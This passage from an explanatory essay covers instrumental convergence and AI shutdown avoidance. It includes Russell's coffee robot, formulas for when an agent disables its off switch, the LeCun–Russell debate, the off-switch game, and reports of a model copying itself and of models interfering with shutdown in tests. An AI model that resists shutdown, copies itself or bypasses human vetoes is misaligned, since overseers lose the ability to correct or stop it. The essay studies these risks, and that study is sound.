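Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. His agents also maximize expected utility and have random goals, but he assumes less about how the goals are distributed: no outcome is favored in advance, no goal is ruled out, and agents almost always care about something. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent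 is practically certain to choose it and would take a small risk to get it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and then Tarsney's measures may not determine which position is more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving each of the rest at one in twelve. An agent that dreads a single outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. We can't tell which position most agents would choose without knowing something about their goals.

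These trade-offs matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most of Tarsney's agents would want such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it required a very large sacrifice. Bostrom's paperclip machine fits this case because he supposed it might have no rivals. Tarsney thinks convergence may have relatively little predictive power in a world of many evenly matched machines.

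Gallow and Tarsney agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that random goals favor keeping options open, and neither shows that real machines would have random goals. Gallow grants that they would for the sake of argument, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued for it. Developers choose what to train for, and their choice might favor goals like fetching milk or goals like making money. Goals like making money reward accumulation much more. The developers' choice probably matters more to premise 5 than how many goals are possible in principle.

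*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the leading informal defense of convergence nor the mathematical theorems establish a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or a similar outcome. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, by Bostrom's 2003 argument the paperclip machine may still have a reason to resist a new goal.

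### Testing language models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) looked for instrumental goals in actual AI systems. It compared language models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, with models trained mainly on human judgments of their answers. The hypothesis was that the models trained heavily by reinforcement learning would pursue instrumental goals more often. In an early experiment, a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked to.

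This is evidence that a model can come up with one of the convergent means when given an ordinary goal. It is weaker evidence about the model's own goals, because the experimenters supplied this one and the model may have held it only during the task. Language models are also trained on many stories about machines that copy themselves, so a model might copy itself because the situation resembles one of those stories. A better test would vary the goal and the downsides of copying, and check whether the model stopped when copying no longer helped.

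## Russell's coffee robot: why a machine would avoid being switched off

Unlike a machine that makes paperclips without limit, Stuart Russell's coffee robot has a sensible goal that it could achieve in ten minutes. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off. An intelligent enough robot will understand that it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way. Staying on therefore becomes an instrumental goal, and disabling the off switch is one way to achieve it. The robot doesn't need a built-in survival instinct or any concern for what happens to it after it delivers the coffee.

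Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his warning that such machines "will resist attempts to switch them off" as they become more intelligent. Omohundro had already argued that his chess robot would resist being switched off, but chess can go on forever. Russell's robot only has to fetch one cup of coffee, which makes it harder to blame the resistance entirely on an endless goal.

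### When disabling the switch is worth it

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth 0. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.95. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, its expected value is 1, so it disables the switch.

Now suppose that disabling the switch costs the robot 0.1. Doing so is then worth only 0.9, and the robot leaves the switch alone.

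In general, let p be the chance of shutdown, V the value of the task and c the value lost by disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V and disabling it is worth V − c, so the robot disables the switch when pV is greater than c. If c is 0.1 and V is 1, the robot disables the switch when the chance of shutdown is above 10%. If V is 10, it does so when the chance is above 1%.

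As with taking resources, the only drawbacks that matter to the robot are those that affect its own goal. If disabling the switch gave the owner an 8% chance of noticing and stopping the robot by other means, doing so would be worth 0.92, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

### Where the line came from

Russell made the general point before he used coffee to illustrate it. At a panel in Washington on June 30, 2015, he warned about machines that figure out how to avoid being turned off, though the InsideSources report on the panel doesn't mention coffee. In undated slides for a talk called *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he listed continued existence as something that helps with any primary goal, and gave calculating pi, making paper clips and curing cancer as sample goals. He used coffee differently in an essay for the online magazine Edge, in which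 a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee and learns that people value it.

The earliest use of the line with an exact date is from May 27, 2016, when Russell spoke on the opening day of MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* in Berkeley. The slides for his talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, list reasons people give for not worrying about AI, including that designers can simply leave out "human" goals like self-preservation. Russell replied that death isn't bad in itself: "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead." His Scientific American article appeared in the June 2016 issue, which may have reached readers before the talk, since magazines often go on sale before their cover date. He may also have used the line in earlier talks that left no record.

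That article contains the idea but not its best-known wording, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The wording appears in *The Off-Switch Game*, a November 2016 paper that Russell co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). The paper credits the article for it. Russell used the example again in 2017, in slides he presented in January (Russell, 2017), in a Vanity Fair article that Fortune (2017) recommended to its readers in March, and in his April TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*.

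### The exchange with LeCun and Zador

In the Vanity Fair article, Russell complained that Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, kept saying machines would have no self-preservation instinct unless people built one in. Russell called this "simply and mathematically false".

Two years later, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" on Scientific American's website. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence, they wrote, doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do". LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and in October 2019 several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

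Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with fixed probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. In Russell's version, the agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best solution is to press the button. Russell stressed that this requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

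This is the rule above with c set to zero, which is why any positive chance of shutdown, "however small", is enough. If pressing the button delayed the coffee by one step, and each step of delay reduced the coffee's value by 1%, the agent would press it only if the chance of shutdown were above 1%.

LeCun said that he understood the argument, but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He also pointed out that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one specialized in stopping it, which he expected to win if it had similar computing power.

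The point about delivery is correct for one cup, but few owners would buy a robot to fetch only one. Suppose the robot must deliver a hundred cups, each worth 1, and before each one there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver about 19 cups. Disabling the switch would therefore gain it about 81, compared with 0.05 if it had only one cup to deliver.

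Adding a safeguard to the objective raises c, and this works in simple cases. In the first example, a penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch is enough to restrain the single-cup robot. But even an enormous penalty would apply only to the actions its designers had described, so the robot could still lock its owner out of the kitchen. Richard Mallah, another participant, similarly objected that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

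LeCun's better argument was that designers don't have to get everything right the first time. They can correct a machine's objective when problems appear, and this is easier than correcting people's behavior through society because designers can change the objective directly. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He added that Facebook was fortunately able to reset the objective.

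Facebook could change its system's objective because the system had no plan for keeping it. The coffee argument is about machines that do plan, and they have much the same reason to prevent a change to their objective as to prevent a shutdown. So we can't assume that correction will work as a backup for the off switch, though it might work well on machines too weak to interfere with it.

Zador questioned whether killing people would be the best solution, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, which would put the coffee at greater risk. He added that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation could instead put an impenetrable shield around its switch. Russell replied that he had only described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was also an outcome he wanted to avoid. Zador is probably right that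 violence is rarely the easiest way for a robot to stay on, which counts against the version of the story in which it kills for coffee. But the argument about shutdown requires only that the robot prevent people from switching it off, and a shield would do that.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that designing good objectives is hard. Zador accepted that value alignment, getting a machine's goals to match what people want, is important and unsolved. Russell limited his mathematical claim to the toy problem and granted that Facebook had corrected its mistake. LeCun still denied that people were at high risk of accidentally building a machine that could threaten humanity and that they couldn't correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the discussion,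 suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later criticized both sides for missing the real question of how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given one's beliefs about a machine's possible goals. The criticism is fair, because Russell's toy problem has one goal and no cost, so it can't be used to estimate how often pV exceeds c for the machines that people will build.

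LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Systems learned in advance to optimize an objective, then carried out their task without referring to it, so they could not come up with new strategies. This objection is much weaker now that language models work through long tasks as agents. In shutdown tests in 2025 and 2026, some of these models interfered with their own shutdown while they had a task to finish, and others allowed it. Researchers disagree about whether the interference shows self-preservation or only confusion about which instructions take priority.

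### Making the robot uncertain

LeCun wanted people to be able to update a machine's objective. Russell meant his remedy to give the machine a reason to let them. It changes premise 1, that the machine is certain of its final goal.

Quanta Magazine (2020) lists the three principles that Russell proposes in *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. He had proposed nearly the same principles in the 2016 article. A robot built this way still has a fixed final goal, but it doesn't know exactly what the goal requires, so it treats its owner's request for coffee as a clue to what the owner wants. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell's view that what people ask for is evidence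 of what they want but "not ground truth". He thought such a robot would have asked Midas whether "everything" included his food and his relatives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the idea into a small game between a robot and a person. The robot has a plan and chooses first. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch; announce the plan and wait for the person to let it continue or switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good the plan is for her.

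Suppose the robot is thinking of buying its owner an expensive espresso machine. It believes there is a 60% chance that the purchase is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 because she needs the money. She knows which is true.

- Buying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Announcing the plan and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the purchase if it is a bad one.

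Waiting is better by 4 on average, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10. The robot gains from leaving its off switch alone, even though it thinks the purchase is probably a good idea.

The gain depends on the owner pressing the switch for a reason. If a power cut had a 40% chance of stopping the robot whether the purchase was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would do better to buy at once. The first coffee robot treats its owner like a power cut, as something that might stop it, whereas the uncertain robot learns something from her decision.

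Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. They contrasted this with an earlier approach by Soares and others, which modified a machine's goal and could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The robot in the espresso example prefers to keep its switch and has no reason to switch itself off, so it remains useful.

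### When the robot stops deferring

The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes more confident, and if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, waiting can result in a loss. The table extends the espresso example to a more confident robot and to an owner who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the purchase is good | Buy at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 5% of the time |
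|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the owner never errs, the benefit of waiting for her decision falls from 4 to zero as the robot becomes certain, and a completely certain robot is indifferent between waiting and acting. When she errs 5% of the time, the robot stops waiting once it is more than 95% confident, because in this example it defers only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

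People would sometimes want a robot to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Their own model of human error is milder than a flat 5% error rate, because the person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Even so, a robot that is confident enough bypasses the switch when the person is unreliable enough.

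Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain will defer but be too inefficient to help anyone.

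Ignoring a mistaken veto does little harm, but a robot that is confident and wrong will ignore correct vetoes too. Suppose the true chance that the purchase is good is 60%, but a faulty model of the owner makes the robot 99% sure. It correctly believes that she errs 5% of the time. It expects 9.8 from buying and 9.4 from waiting, so it buys. In fact, buying is worth 2 on average and waiting would have been worth 5.5. The robot reasoned correctly from its beliefs, so better reasoning from the same beliefs wouldn't help. People need the off switch because a robot can be wrong about what they want, and here that same error leads the robot to bypass it.

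The game also makes the owner's decision the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide whether to go ahead. For example, a robot that could read its owner's bank statements might disable its switch and not ask her about the espresso machine, and if it misread the statements, she could not switch it off.

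The example also assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one. This is easy when the plan involves an espresso machine, but much harder when it took a superintelligent machine to devise. She would make more mistakes in judging such a plan, and the machine would expect her to. It would therefore have the least reason to defer on the plans that people found hardest to understand, unless it was also less sure of its own judgment about them.
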